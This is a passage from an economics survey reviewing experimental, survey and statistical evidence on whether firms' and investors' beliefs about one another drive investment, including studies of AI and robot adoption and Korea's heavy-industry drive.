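To see whether people respond to public signals as strongly as the theory predicts, experimenters use a game in which each player picks a number and earns more the closer it is to θ and to the partner's number. Suppose matching θ and matching the partner count equally, and each player sees a private signal and an equally accurate public one. Someone who cared only about θ would give each signal a weight of 1/2. In equilibrium, players give the public signal a weight of 2/3. A player who expects the partner to weight the signals equally, and reasons no further, gives the public signal a weight of 0.625.

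*Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025) reports that subjects in Cornand and Heinemann (2014) gave public information more weight as matching others became more important, as predicted, but less weight than in equilibrium. Limited reasoning would produce this underweighting. Dale and Morgan (2012), however, found that subjects gave imprecise public signals too much weight.

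Szkup and Trevino ran a similar game with 466 subjects, most of whom bought their private signals. In the main version, the public signal had a typical error of only 1, so the best choice was the cheapest private signal, which had an error of 10. Many subjects paid six times as much for a signal with an error of 2. When both members of a pair bought that signal, each should have given it a weight of about 0.16, but subjects gave it much more. Subjects who played alone, and only had to match θ, used their signals almost correctly.

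Subjects relied too much on their private signals even when their partner was a computer that they knew played optimally, so doubt about the partner's competence was not the reason. Telling each subject the best statistical guess of what their partner had seen sharply reduced the excess weight on private signals, and eliminated it among those who had bought the cheapest signal. The excess weight also disappeared when the public signal was poor and private signals deserved most of the weight anyway. Subjects apparently found it hard to work out what someone else knew. If managers have the same difficulty, a gloomy forecast will depress investment less than the publicity multiplier implies.

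## Surveys of what firms and investors think others believe

Laboratory subjects can say what they expect a partner to do, but the game gives them little else to think about. Managers and investors may not form views about what others believe, or may form them and ignore them. Researchers can use surveys to check both possibilities, and in a few recent surveys they also tell firms what their competitors are doing.

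### Managers' guesses about other managers

Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, in *Do You Know That I Know That You Know…?*, surveyed managers in New Zealand in late 2017 and early 2018. They invited 10,100 firms with at least six employees, and the general managers of just over 1,000 answered by phone. About half took part again three months later.

Each manager assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation over the next twelve months, then did the same for other managers' inflation forecasts. Managers also forecast unemployment and wages, but the questions about other managers' beliefs covered only inflation, and no question covered rivals' investment plans. The survey can therefore show whether managers hold beliefs about others' beliefs, but not whether optimism about other firms' investment affects their own investment.

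| | Own forecast of inflation (%) | Guess of others' forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Spread across managers (standard deviation) | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Average manager's uncertainty (standard deviation) | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Managers' own inflation expectations and their estimates of what others expected were almost equal on average, but only 2 per cent of managers gave the same figure for both. The correlation between the two was 0.68, so managers who expected high inflation usually thought others did too.

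Public information can explain why managers were surer of one another's forecasts than of inflation itself. Suppose every manager gives a weight of w to private information and 1 − w to public news. To guess another manager's forecast, a manager has to guess that person's private information, and the best guess is the manager's own forecast. The manager's private information therefore gets a weight of only w × w in the guess. Guesses about others should then vary w times as much as forecasts do, and managers should be w times as uncertain about others' forecasts as about inflation. In the table, these ratios are 0.77 and 0.82, a difference small enough to be chance.

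The same simple model also wrongly implies that a manager's forecast and guess have a correlation of 1, and that each manager's uncertainty is as large as the disagreement among managers. The disagreement was about 3 points, while each manager's uncertainty was about 1 point.

Coibion and colleagues then gave randomly chosen groups of managers different information and asked everyone for new forecasts. The next table shows how much of an initial 1-point gap between two managers' forecasts remained. Some of the gap closed even without information, because the new question asked for a single number instead of probabilities.

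| Information | Gap left in own forecasts | Gap left in guesses of others' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.7 | about 0.7 |
| Other managers' average forecast (3.3%) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Other managers' average guess of others' forecasts (3.5%) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Inflation over the past year | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The figures of 3.3 and 3.5 per cent are nearly the same, yet managers gave up almost all of their earlier view on hearing the 3.5 and only part of it on hearing the 3.3. This contradicts the simple model, which predicts a weaker response to news about second-order beliefs because managers are already more certain of them. Coibion and colleagues come closest to matching the data when they assume that managers disagree about long-run inflation whatever information they receive. Such disagreement violates the common prior assumption, so the result gives some support to theorists who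 drop it, although the survey has too little data to determine all the parameters of the richer model.

The changes in belief were still visible three months later and affected decisions. When a message raised a manager's expected inflation by 1 point, the firm's fixed assets grew by about 0.2 percentage points more than it had planned. The effect was positive in all four groups that received information, ranging from 0.14 to 0.34. Employment rose by about 0.4 points in most groups but not in the group that heard both averages. Prices did not respond.

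It is unclear which belief changed the firms' plans, because a message that changed a manager's own forecast also changed the manager's guess about others. In the group that heard both averages, the separate estimates for fixed assets are 0.17 for the manager's own forecast and 0.06 for the guess about others. The estimate for the guess could easily be zero.

### Investors who think others are optimistic

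In *Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings*, Gorodnichenko and Yin (2024) separate investors' own expectations of stock returns from their beliefs about what other investors expect. They surveyed 3,372 employed Americans who owned shares in November 2023, and 2,151 people answered a second survey in February 2024. On average, respondents expected the S&P 500 index of large US companies to return 3.4 per cent over twelve months and thought other investors expected 3.8 per cent. The correlation between the two beliefs was 0.51.

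One randomly chosen group read that the companies' earnings had grown by about 2 per cent over the past year, compared with an average of 7.5 per cent over the past decade. Another read that other participants expected a return of 3.21 per cent, compared with a past average of 9 per cent. The news about earnings lowered respondents' own forecasts and their guesses about others' forecasts by about 1 point each. The news about other participants lowered the guesses about others by 1.4 points but respondents' own forecasts by only 0.2. Because the messages affected the two beliefs differently, Gorodnichenko and Yin could estimate the effect of each belief.

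Three months later, respondents whose own expected return had risen by 1 point held about 1.5 percentage points more of their wealth in shares and similar assets. Believing that others expected 1 point more led them to hold about 1.4 points less. When the calculation included only one of these two beliefs, the effects were much smaller and statistically insignificant.

Gorodnichenko and Yin attribute the negative effect to other investors' optimism already being in the price. Someone who expects others to be enthusiastic and then sees an ordinary price concludes that the news must be worse than it seemed. Someone who can buy before the others should do the opposite, but only 22.5 per cent of respondents thought they reacted to news faster than other investors. The effect was larger among those who thought they were slower, although the estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise.

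Some investors try to profit from others' optimism. In *Speculating on Higher Order Beliefs*, Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan (2024) studied more than 12,000 responses, from 2001 to 2023, to a survey started by the economist Robert Shiller. The survey goes by post each month to 500 wealthy individuals and 500 professional investors, with a target of 20 to 50 responses from each group. About a third of each group agreed that share prices would eventually fall substantially, but that it was best to stay heavily invested for now because prices would probably rise for a while.

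Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan infer from other answers why these people thought prices should keep rising, since the survey didn't include that question. Respondents who thought others were too optimistic also tended to think shares were overvalued, and they expected unusually high returns over the next one to three months, followed by lower ones. This suggests they expected the enthusiasm to grow before it faded, but they would have given similar answers if they simply believed that rising prices keep rising for a time. In either case, an investor who bought and sold in line with the average one-month forecast would have lost money on average.

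### Buying a share and building a plant

These results don't carry over directly to firms' investment, because other people's optimism affects the returns on a share and a plant differently. Suppose a share will be worth 100 next year. If other investors' enthusiasm pushes today's price from 95 to 105, someone who buys afterwards loses 5 instead of gaining 5. In the two-firm game, the other firm's investment raises the project's return and leaves its cost unchanged. Real plants cost more to build in a boom, but each may also have more customers.

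Shares are also much easier to sell than plants. An investor who expects others to be enthusiastic for two months can buy now and sell in six weeks, even if the shares are worth less than they cost. A firm whose plant takes two years to build gains nothing from two months of enthusiasm and may not find a buyer for a half-finished plant. It has to forecast what other firms will do over the plant's whole life.

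Another difference is that a speculator's profit from an overvalued share comes from the next buyer, while both firms profit when they invest together in the two-firm game. The fall in shareholdings that Gorodnichenko and Yin found is therefore not evidence against complementarity in investment.

### Telling firms what their competitors are doing

Few experiments have told firms about their rivals' investment and measured how the firms' own plans changed. The main ones are recent European studies of robots and artificial intelligence.

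*The Innovation Race* (2025), by Cullen, Faia and colleagues, used the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms guessed what share of similar companies used robots or AI. A randomly chosen half then read a figure calculated from the previous year's survey. Firms' initial guesses were 25 percentage points too low on average.

| | Not informed (%) | Informed (%) |
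|---|---|---|
| Share of similar firms expected to use robots or AI by 2027 | 19.3 | 27.4 |
| Firms planning to use robots by 2027 | 37.6 | 44.3 |

The information had no clear effect on plans to use AI, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on robots. Using the changes in firms' beliefs, Cullen and colleagues calculate that a firm becomes 0.7 percentage points more likely to plan to use robots for each extra percentage point in the share of competitors it expects to adopt them. If this were the reaction slope, the multiplier would be about 3.4.

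There are several reasons not to read it that way. The belief concerns robots and AI together, while the outcome is robots alone. Most firms could also change their first guess after reading the correct figure, and some seem to have done so, so Cullen and colleagues had to estimate the informed firms' initial guesses from those of similar uninformed firms. The comparison in the table doesn't depend on those estimates, but it measures only what firms say they will do. The experiment's registration, Cullen's *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (2025), includes a plan to survey firms again after twelve months to find out what they did.

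A more basic problem is that news about competitors can change two beliefs at once. A firm that learns many similar firms have bought robots may infer that robots probably work well and raise its estimate of θ. It may also want robots because its rivals will have them, and only this second motive is strategic complementarity. Cullen and colleagues argue that learning must play some part, because the effect also appeared in concentrated markets and among firms with high profit margins, where firms have less reason to fear their rivals.

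Even a firm that buys robots to avoid falling behind doesn't fit the usual story of coordination failure. It loses customers when its rivals buy robots, so, as with the competing advertisers, firms that expected more investment from their rivals would invest more without ending up better off.

The low expectations were also not self-fulfilling. Uninformed firms thought that 19 per cent of similar companies would use robots or AI by 2027, but 28 per cent of surveyed firms already used AI in 2025. Of the uninformed firms, 52 per cent planned to use generative AI themselves, at least experimentally, which suggests that the investment was worthwhile for many of them whatever their competitors did.

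Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries (*Innovation without borders?*). They told half of the firms what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. The informed firms then planned to spend 10.1 per cent of their investment on AI over the next year, compared with 8.3 per cent among the other firms. A firm planned to spend 0.57 percentage points more of its investment on AI for each extra percentage point of domestic firms it expected to invest in AI. Expecting more investment by firms in the three large countries had no significant effect.

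The 0.57 is not a reaction slope either, since it relates the number of firms investing to the AI share of one firm's budget. A firm that moves money from lorries to software raises that share without investing more overall. The gap between domestic and foreign firms is more informative, though either competition or learning could explain it. Domestic firms are closer competitors, but they also work under similar conditions, so their choices are better evidence of whether AI would be profitable. Baumann and colleagues find a stronger response where the domestic market is less concentrated, which suggests that competition matters. In Italy the estimates went in the opposite direction, though not significantly.

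One experiment has followed firms long enough to see what they did. Menkhoff, in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, told randomly chosen German firms about measured productivity gains from AI and about adoption in their industry. Both messages made firms think AI more productive. A year later, among firms where the person who answered the survey had a lot of say in decisions, those given the information were more likely to have adopted AI. This is good evidence that the information changed investment, but the beliefs that changed were about the technology, so it is evidence of learning about θ. The news about competitors also led firms that already used AI to cut their prices, which suggests they were worried about losing their lead.

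### What a confidence index measures

The business and consumer confidence figures reported in newspapers come from other surveys, which ask simpler questions. The University of Michigan asks American households how their finances compare with a year ago and how they will look in a year, what business conditions will be like over the next year and the next five years, and whether it is a good time to buy major household goods. For each question, it subtracts the percentage of unfavourable answers from the percentage of favourable ones, then adds up the results and scales the total so that 1966 equals 100. The ifo Institute in Munich asks German firms every month whether business is good, satisfactory or poor, and whether it will improve, stay the same or get worse over the next six months. Its index combines the balance of positive over negative answers to each question. The OECD rescales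 such national surveys to make them comparable, with 100 as the long-run average.

A survey balance, the percentage of firms that are optimistic minus the percentage that are pessimistic, does not show how much firms disagree. It is 20 if 60 per cent are optimistic and 40 per cent pessimistic, and also if 20 per cent are optimistic and the rest expect no change. The extent of disagreement matters for theories in which each firm's decision depends on how its outlook compares with that of others.

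The larger problem is that no question covers what other households or firms will do. A manager who tells ifo that business will improve may have a better product, or may expect customers to spend more because they too are confident. The manager gives the same answer either way, so the published index mixes views of fundamentals with views of others, and the two can't be separated from the index alone.

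Shiller's survey asks separately whether shares are overvalued and whether other people are too optimistic, but this only partly separates the two beliefs. In months when respondents were one standard deviation more inclined than usual to think others too optimistic, they were also 0.59 standard deviations more inclined to call shares overvalued. Their belief that others were too optimistic also followed the economy, from a high in mid-2007 to a low in 2008–2009, so even a direct question about other people's mood picks up news about fundamentals.

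The survey's wording also causes problems. It asks people whether they agree with the statement that many others are very optimistic and that they must be careful not to be influenced by them, then asks the same about pessimism. Among individual investors, 59 per cent agreed with the first statement and 62 per cent with the second, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

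## Statistical studies of confidence and of rivals' investment

When a confidence index rises before a boom, confidence may have caused the boom, or people may have seen it coming. Data on firms raise the same difficulty. Firms in one industry tend to invest at the same time, perhaps because each responds to the others or because all have heard the same news.

### Two stories with the same correlation

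Suppose two firms invest according to their own news, and one firm's news has nothing to do with the other's. Each firm also invests 0.2 more for every unit the other invests. The correlation between their investments is then

2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.38.

Now suppose the firms ignore each other, but 5/13 of the variation in each firm's news is common to both. The correlation between their investments is again 5/13, or about 0.38. A line fitted to the two firms' investments has a slope of about 0.38 in both cases, although the true reaction slope is 0.2 in the first case and 0 in the second. More data of the same kind would not show which case holds.

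An event that changes firm 2's investment for reasons irrelevant to firm 1 would help, such as a tax refund that only firm 2 receives. In the first case, firm 1 then invests 0.2 more for each extra unit that firm 2 invests, while in the second its investment doesn't change. Economists call a variable that picks out such events an *instrument*. A good instrument affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause.

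The same test works for confidence. Suppose growth averages 3 per cent after years of high confidence and 1 per cent after years of low confidence. A groundless rise in confidence in what would otherwise be a low-confidence year would raise growth to 3 per cent if confidence causes growth, but leave it at 1 per cent if people merely foresee growth.

### Does confidence carry news?

Barsky and Sims (2012), in *Information, Animal Spirits, and the Meaning of Innovations in Consumer Confidence*, had no instrument for confidence and relied instead on how long its effects last. They combined US data from 1960 to 2008 with answers to the Michigan survey's question about whether the next five years will bring mostly good times or widespread unemployment. After a surprise rise in confidence, meaning one that earlier data did not predict, output hardly changes at first. But ten years after a rise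 of one standard deviation, output and consumption are about 0.6 per cent higher than they would have been without it. Barsky and Sims reasoned that the effects of groundless optimism should fade, so a lasting rise suggests that people had real news about future productivity.

That reasoning alone cannot separate news from error, because people who could tell that their optimism was groundless would drop it. Barsky and Sims therefore fitted a model in which households see a blurred signal of future productivity, so some of their optimism is justified and some is a mistake. Mistakes and survey noise account for about half of the unexpected changes in confidence, but for almost none of the link between confidence and later output. When they instead chose parameters to maximize the influence of mistakes, consumption initially jumped far more than it does in the data. Choi, Jeong and colleagues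 (2023), in *News or Animal Spirits?*, repeated the exercise with data covering the Great Recession and individual states, and confirmed the main finding.

The test's main limitation is that households in the model can be wrong only about productivity. Barsky and Sims state in a footnote that their notion of animal spirits leaves out sunspots, because economists typically find the conditions for them implausible. The result is good evidence against mistaken forecasts of productivity as a major cause of booms, but it is little evidence about the role of optimism concerning other firms. The argument from lasting effects also assumes that the economy has only one long-run state, whereas in Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model a temporary shock can lower output permanently.

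### Politics and house prices

Other researchers have looked for changes in confidence that start outside the local economy. According to the San Francisco Fed's *How Persistent Are the Effects of Sentiment Shocks?* (2018), Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel used only the part of each US state's optimism that political differences explain. They assumed that a party's fortunes in Washington do not depend on economic conditions in any one state. States that were more optimistic for political reasons then grew faster, an effect the San Francisco Fed calls "positive and rather large".

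The assumption is open to question because a government may favour the states that support it, which could by itself raise output there. The data cover the presidencies of George W. Bush and Barack Obama, so the White House changed party only once, in the middle of the Great Recession, when states were faring very differently for other reasons.

Studies of households find smaller effects. In *The Effect of Economic Sentiment on Consumption*, Makridis (2019) compared people whose friends had seen house prices grow at different rates. A one-standard-deviation rise in a person's optimism about the economy increased their spending on non-durable goods by 0.16 to 0.22 per cent. Mian and co-authors (2015) found that changes in people's views of government policy had limited effects on their spending.

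### Mass shootings

Lagerborg, Pappa and Ravn (2021), in *Sentimental Business Cycles*, used the number of people killed in mass shootings in the United States as an instrument for confidence. They counted shootings in public places with at least seven deaths, leaving out gang crime and personal disputes. These shootings make people more pessimistic but have no obvious economic cause, and Lagerborg and colleagues argue that a single shooting is unlikely to prompt enough public spending to affect the economy directly.

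The main data run from January 1965 to August 2007. When shootings lower the Michigan index of consumer expectations, it stays low for a little over a year. Industrial production reaches its lowest point after about seven months, and unemployment stays higher for more than a year. Firms advertise fewer vacancies, and households buy less, especially durable goods such as cars. Such shifts in confidence account for 20 to 25 per cent of the unpredictable movement in industrial production six months to a year ahead, and around 20 per cent of that in unemployment.

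These results conflict with Barsky and Sims's. If confidence had fallen because of bad news about productivity, productivity should later have fallen too, but it barely responded. Lagerborg and colleagues also tried an approach closer to Barsky and Sims's, treating every surprise in the index as a change in mood. With this approach, productivity fell, and stock prices fell significantly. This suggests that an ordinary surprise in confidence mixes mood with fundamentals, and that the two studies partly measured different things.

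The evidence comes from only 21 shootings. Dropping any one of them hardly changes the estimated path of confidence, but the instrument is fragile. Its strength is usually judged by a statistic that should be above about 10. This statistic is 11.0 or 14.7 in the main sample, depending on the method, but between 2.8 and 7.3 when the data run to November 2018, by which time shootings had become much more frequent. Lagerborg and colleagues also chose how many months of past data to include to maximize this statistic, which makes the instrument look stronger than it is.

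A shooting may also affect spending without changing anyone's view of the economy, for example if people avoid shopping centres out of fear. Pappa reports in *Mass shootings, sentiment, and the business cycle* that people living in the county of a shooting became more pessimistic than people elsewhere. This supports the claim that shootings affect expectations, but not that they affect spending only through expectations.

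Even if the estimates are right, they show that gloomier households lead to less production, which could happen without any coordination problem among firms. In Lagerborg and colleagues' model, the fear of unemployment is self-fulfilling because households that fear it save more, so firms sell less and hire fewer people. The data fit this model, but they would also fit a simple fall in demand.

### Optimism in company reports

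All of these studies concern households. *The Macroeconomics of Narratives* (Flynn and Sastry, 2024) is the most direct study of how shared stories about the economy affect firms. Flynn and Sastry define narratives as views of the economy that may be wrong and that spread between firms.

Their main source is the 10-K, the annual report that every listed US company must file with the regulator. They counted the positive and negative words in about 100,000 of these reports, covering 1995 to 2018, using word lists compiled for financial writing, where a word like "liability" is not necessarily bad news. They put the two counts on a common scale and subtracted the negative from the positive. They classed a firm as optimistic in a given year if the result was above the median for the whole sample.

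Flynn and Sastry then compared each firm with others in its industry in the same year, after allowing for each firm's usual rate of hiring.

| What the comparison also allows for | Extra employment growth at optimistic firms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.6 |
| Productivity and past employment | 3.1 |
| Also debt, share returns and market value | 2.5 |
| Productivity and past employment, with growth measured a year later | 2.2 |

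Optimism had a similar effect on investment. The IMF's *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (2025), a later summary of the research, puts the effect on hiring at 2.6 points.

Optimistic firms' productivity later grew no faster than other firms', and their profitability and share returns were worse, which suggests that their optimism did not come from good news that outsiders could not see. Their managers' sales forecasts were also more likely to prove too high, though only a small part of the sample published such forecasts. Flynn and Sastry found a similar effect on hiring when optimism changed because a chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired.

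The poor results of optimistic firms don't rule out self-fulfilling optimism. The comparison is between firms in the same industry and year, so it leaves out any effect that optimism has on all of them together. A firm that is more optimistic than its rivals resembles the firm that invests alone in the two-firm game. That firm loses money, although both firms would gain by investing together.

### Does optimism spread?

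Flynn and Sastry next estimated how a firm's chance of being optimistic depended on conditions a year earlier. The chance was 2.9 percentage points higher when the share of optimistic firms had been 10 points higher. It was 21 points higher if the firm itself had been optimistic, and 0.8 points higher for each extra point of economic growth. Optimism also spread within industries, at nearly the same rate as across the economy.

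Firms might become optimistic one after another because the same good news reaches them at different times. To check this, Flynn and Sastry controlled for growth in the two years before and after each report. The estimated effect of other firms' optimism stayed between 2.4 and 3.4 points, but the lowest estimate, which has the most controls, is too imprecise to rule out zero. The industry estimates held up better. Companies might also copy one another's phrasing without becoming more optimistic themselves.

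To turn these figures into effects on the whole economy, Flynn and Sastry needed to know how strongly firms respond to one another. They took a reaction slope of 0.49 from standard assumptions about prices and labour supply, rather than estimating it from the filings. This slope gives a multiplier of 1.96, so output falls by about 0.7 per cent if the share of optimistic firms falls by 10 percentage points. Half of this comes from the newly pessimistic firms hiring less, and half from all firms responding to weaker demand. With a multiplier of 1.33, which Flynn and Sastry cite from other research, the fall would be about 0.5 per cent.

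By this calculation, falling optimism accounts for 32 per cent of the output lost between 2000 and 2002 and 18 per cent of the loss between 2007 and 2009. Optimism also raised output noticeably in the booms of the mid-1990s and mid-2000s, and it accounts for 19 per cent of the variance of output over the whole period. Some of that optimism was a response to growth. When Flynn and Sastry removed the independent shocks to optimism from their model, optimism's share of the variance fell from 19 per cent to 5 per cent. When they kept the shocks but stopped optimism from persisting, spreading or following growth, it fell to 4 per cent. Shocks and contagion together therefore account for much more of the variance than either does alone.

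The estimates suggest that optimism or pessimism across the economy would fade. With the persistence of a firm's own optimism, the influence of other firms and the feedback through growth all included, about 55 per cent of a wave of optimism survives to the next year and about 31 per cent to the year after. A wave would sustain itself only if at least 100 per cent survived each year. Some narrower stories that Flynn and Sastry traced in the filings reach or approach that level, but overall optimism, which combines many of them, does not.

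The study is good evidence that firms act on more than their measurable prospects. Its evidence for the size of the effect on the economy is weaker, because that depends on a slope taken from other work. The study also treats every firm's optimism alike, whereas in the calibrated model of *Granular Sentiments*, changes in sentiment among the fifth of firms closest to final customers explain 70 per cent of sentiment-driven fluctuations and 20 per cent of all fluctuations.

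### How firms respond to their rivals

Other economists have tried to measure directly how firms respond to one another. Bustamante and Frésard (2017), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, found a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 between a listed US firm's investment and that of firms selling similar products, much as in the example of the two firms. They prove that simply fitting a line to such data overstates how strongly firms respond, because rivals share some of the same information.

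Bustamante and Frésard's instrument for a rival's investment is based on geography. For example, a furniture maker in Austin may have a rival in Boston. The Boston firm tends to invest when its neighbours in unrelated trades, such as makers of optical equipment, invest, perhaps because they exchange views on business trends. The Austin firm does not hear those conversations. Bustamante and Frésard therefore used investment by these neighbours to predict the Boston firm's investment, then measured how the Austin firm responded to that predicted investment.

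Bustamante and Frésard applied this to more than 6,000 firms between 1996 and 2011. When rivals' predicted investment rose by one standard deviation, the average firm invested 10 per cent more. The Austin firm might, however, have heard the same news from another source. To check, they replaced each rival with a random firm from the same city in an unrelated trade, and repeated this 1,000 times. The Austin firm did not respond to these false rivals.

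The reaction slope implied by the 10 per cent depends on the size of a standard deviation. If it is half of average investment, a firm invests 0.2 units more for each extra unit its rivals invest. If it is a quarter, the slope is 0.4. Several equilibria can exist only if the slope reaches 1 somewhere, which would require a standard deviation as small as a tenth of average investment. So small a standard deviation seems unlikely, given how much industries differ and how sharply investment moves between booms and slumps, although the predicted part of rivals' investment will vary less than the whole.

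Bustamante and Frésard think firms respond to rivals' investment mainly because it reveals what those rivals know, so even a high slope here would not imply a coordination failure. In their model, a rival's new capacity lowers prices, which makes a firm's own investment less profitable, but it also reveals that the rival expects strong demand. In their data, the response was larger among smaller firms and those with less precise information, which have more to learn. In terms of the two-firm game, rivals' investment raises a firm's estimate of θ.

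Learning from rivals can still spread mistakes. Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues (2016), in *Ripple Effects of Noise on Corporate Investment*, found that firms cut investment significantly when their rivals' share prices fell for reasons unrelated to fundamentals. They suggest that managers use these prices as information and cannot fully filter out the noise. A fall in one furniture maker's share price can therefore lead other furniture makers to build fewer factories, even if demand for furniture has not changed.

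### Why one industry's slope is not the economy's

Firms in the same industry compete for customers, while firms in different industries employ one another's customers. Suppose a firm invests 0.3 units more when its industry rivals all invest one unit more, and another 0.5 when firms in other industries do the same. If all firms expand together, higher wages and interest rates reduce its response by 0.2. The slope for the whole economy is then 0.6, and the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

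A study of rivals measures only the 0.3. If other industries added 0.9 and wages and interest rates took away only 0.1, the total would be 1.1, and several equilibria would be possible. If firms competed harder for workers, the total could also be below 0.3. Economists cannot measure these wider effects by comparing firms within the same year, because the effects reach every firm at once and drop out of the comparison.

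Low estimates of the reaction slope from ordinary years weaken the case for several equilibria but do not rule them out. At any equilibrium that survives small disturbances, the slope is below 1, since otherwise a small change would keep growing. An economy that spends most of its time near such an equilibrium will therefore show a slope below 1 even if another equilibrium exists. In the earlier worked example, the slope is 1.5 when the others invest 0.5, but only 0.54 when they invest 0.9. An economist who saw firms only in good years would measure the smaller slope and might wrongly conclude that investment could not collapse.

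### Estimating a global game directly

Another approach is to assume a particular coordination game and find the payoffs that best explain what happened. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) does this for coups d'état. In its model, a coup attempt occurs in a given country and year if overthrowing the government would benefit those who take part. Each potential participant then observes the government's strength, s, with a private error and decides whether to join. The coup succeeds if the share who join is at least s. Those who join gain b if it succeeds and lose k if it fails.

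When the private errors are tiny, a participant at the cutoff thinks every turnout equally likely, as in the earlier games with many players, so the chance that turnout reaches s is 1 − s. Joining breaks even when b × (1 − s) equals k × s, so coups succeed if

s < b / (b + k).

If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, a coup succeeds whenever half the participants are enough to bring down the government. If the gain is three times the loss, it can succeed even when nearly three-quarters must join.

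Baker and colleagues can estimate the model because the game has a single equilibrium. If it had several, the same circumstances could lead to success or failure, and the model would give no probabilities without an extra rule for choosing between equilibria. For any guess about how a country's circumstances affect b, k and s, the model gives the probability that no coup is attempted, that one fails and that one succeeds. Baker and colleagues look for the guess that makes the historical record most likely. They can then use the estimates to calculate how outcomes would change if governments were stronger or participants better informed.

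To separate the benefits of a coup from its feasibility, Baker and colleagues need circumstances that affect one but not the other. Their work has few precedents. They mention a 2014 study by Schroth and co-authors, who estimated a model of runs on short-term corporate debt, and 2024 work by Cipriani and co-authors, who used payment records to identify bank runs.

Investment researchers could borrow the method, replacing the benefit with the profit from a joint project and the government's strength with the share of firms that must take part. A subsidy to each investor would change the profit, while a larger railway, which needs more customers, would mainly change the required share. The hard part would be finding failed projects. Failed coups make the news, but an industrial project that too few firms joined may never get beyond a feasibility study.

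The method also assumes a single equilibrium, so it cannot test whether there are several, and Heinemann's experiment with unequal players suggests that people may follow a simpler rule than the global game implies. In Izmalkov and Yildiz's game, optimism about others raises investment just as a better project does. An economist who assumed a common prior would therefore mistake greater optimism for a better project, unless survey answers about other firms' outlook were available to tell the two apart.

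## Industrial drives and technology booms

Historical episodes affect whole economies, so they include effects that comparisons between firms in the same year leave out, but each happened only once. If an industry keeps growing after its subsidies end, the subsidies may have moved the economy from a bad equilibrium to a good one, or they may have paid for factories that were worth running anyway while world demand happened to be growing. A single episode can fit the theory, but it can rarely show that the theory's mechanism was necessary for the outcome.

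### South Korea's heavy industry drive

In late 1972 the South Korean government launched the Heavy and Chemical Industry Drive, a programme of cheap credit and other support for steel, machinery, electronics, chemicals and a few related sectors. It ended after the assassination of President Park Chung-hee in 1979. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared the targeted industries with the rest of manufacturing before and after 1973. The targeted industries expanded and became more competitive internationally, industries that bought their products also gained, and these benefits continued after the drive ended.

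A model with two steady states predicts lasting effects from a temporary push, but so does a simpler explanation in which firms learn by producing, or in which steel mills built in 1976 are still running ten years later. The gains of downstream industries show a positive spillover, but not that investment in steel made shipbuilders want to invest more.

Politics largely determined the timing, so the government was not just backing industries that were already taking off, which makes such comparisons more convincing. Lane's online appendix describes how President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support, which raised the risk that American troops would leave Korea. Choi and Shim (2026) add that Park had just suspended the constitution and wanted fast growth to legitimise his rule.

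Choi and Shim tested for complementarity more directly. They digitised 1,634 contracts from 1970 to 1982 in which Korean firms acquired foreign technology, mostly blueprints and training. Some deals collapsed after the government had approved them, for example because the foreign partner went bankrupt. Choi and Shim compared the Korean firms in these deals with similar firms in the same region and sector whose contracts went through. Seven years later, the firms that got the technology had 61 per cent higher sales, and their productivity, measured by revenue, had doubled. But the comparison started with only 38 failed deals, and in 25 of them the Korean firm later acquired technology elsewhere and dropped out of the comparison, so the seven-year figures are based on few firms.

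Choi and Shim used business groups to test whether technology adoption spread among local firms, because a group's decisions could raise adoption in one place for reasons unrelated to conditions there. For example, Samsung owned electronics firms in Suwon and in Ulsan, 283 kilometres apart, so a group-wide decision to buy foreign technology raised adoption in Ulsan. When the share of adopters among a firm's local peers rose by 1 percentage point, firms that never adopted sold 2.7 per cent more. The probability that a firm signed a new technology contract rose by 0.85 percentage points, compared with an average of about 6 per cent a year.

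The effect on new contracts is evidence of strategic complementarity, but 0.85 is not a reaction slope, because it relates the number of past adopters to the number of new contracts. Part of the effect may also come from firms learning about θ. Firms tended to buy from the same countries as their neighbours had, as one would expect if they were copying choices that had worked.

In Choi and Shim's model, the larger the share of firms using modern technology in one period, the more productive every local firm is in the next. Higher productivity makes goods cheaper, which also makes adoption cheaper because firms pay for new technology partly in goods. The share of adopters therefore depends on the previous period's share, and, as in the earlier worked example, a tipping point separates a low-adoption state from a high-adoption one. A temporary subsidy can move the economy past the tipping point.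 Both states exist only if the direct gains from adoption and the spillovers are of medium size.

Firms in Choi and Shim's model decide whether to adopt by looking at current profits, so expectations about other firms play no part. The starting share of adopters determines the path the economy follows. Choi and Shim ensure this by assuming an elasticity of substitution above 2, which rules out the kind of demand complementarity that Chamley described. Optimism in 1972 would have changed the outcome only by leading more firms to adopt. The Korean evidence therefore supports the idea that an economy can get stuck more than the idea that confidence can free it.

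The subsidies in the fitted model amount to 6 per cent of adopters' spending on inputs, or about 0.6 per cent of GDP. Without them, heavy manufacturing's long-run share of GDP would have been 27 per cent smaller, at just under 10 per cent instead of 13. The share was 6 per cent before the drive, so even in this model much of the rise does not depend on the subsidies. Welfare was 14.6 per cent higher with the push, but regional effects ranged from a loss of 1.2 per cent to a gain of 83.8 per cent.

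These estimates have changed a great deal between versions. In Choi and Shim (2022), *Technology adoption and late industrialization*, the share of GDP was 15 percentage points lower without subsidies, compared with 3.6 points in the latest version. In their 2024 draft, the subsidies raised the share by only 8.6 per cent. The sign of the effect has stayed the same, but its size evidently depends on the rest of the model. The second steady state is also partly a projection, because the contract data end in 1982 and the model economy takes until about 2004 to settle, with everything except adoption held at its 1980 level.

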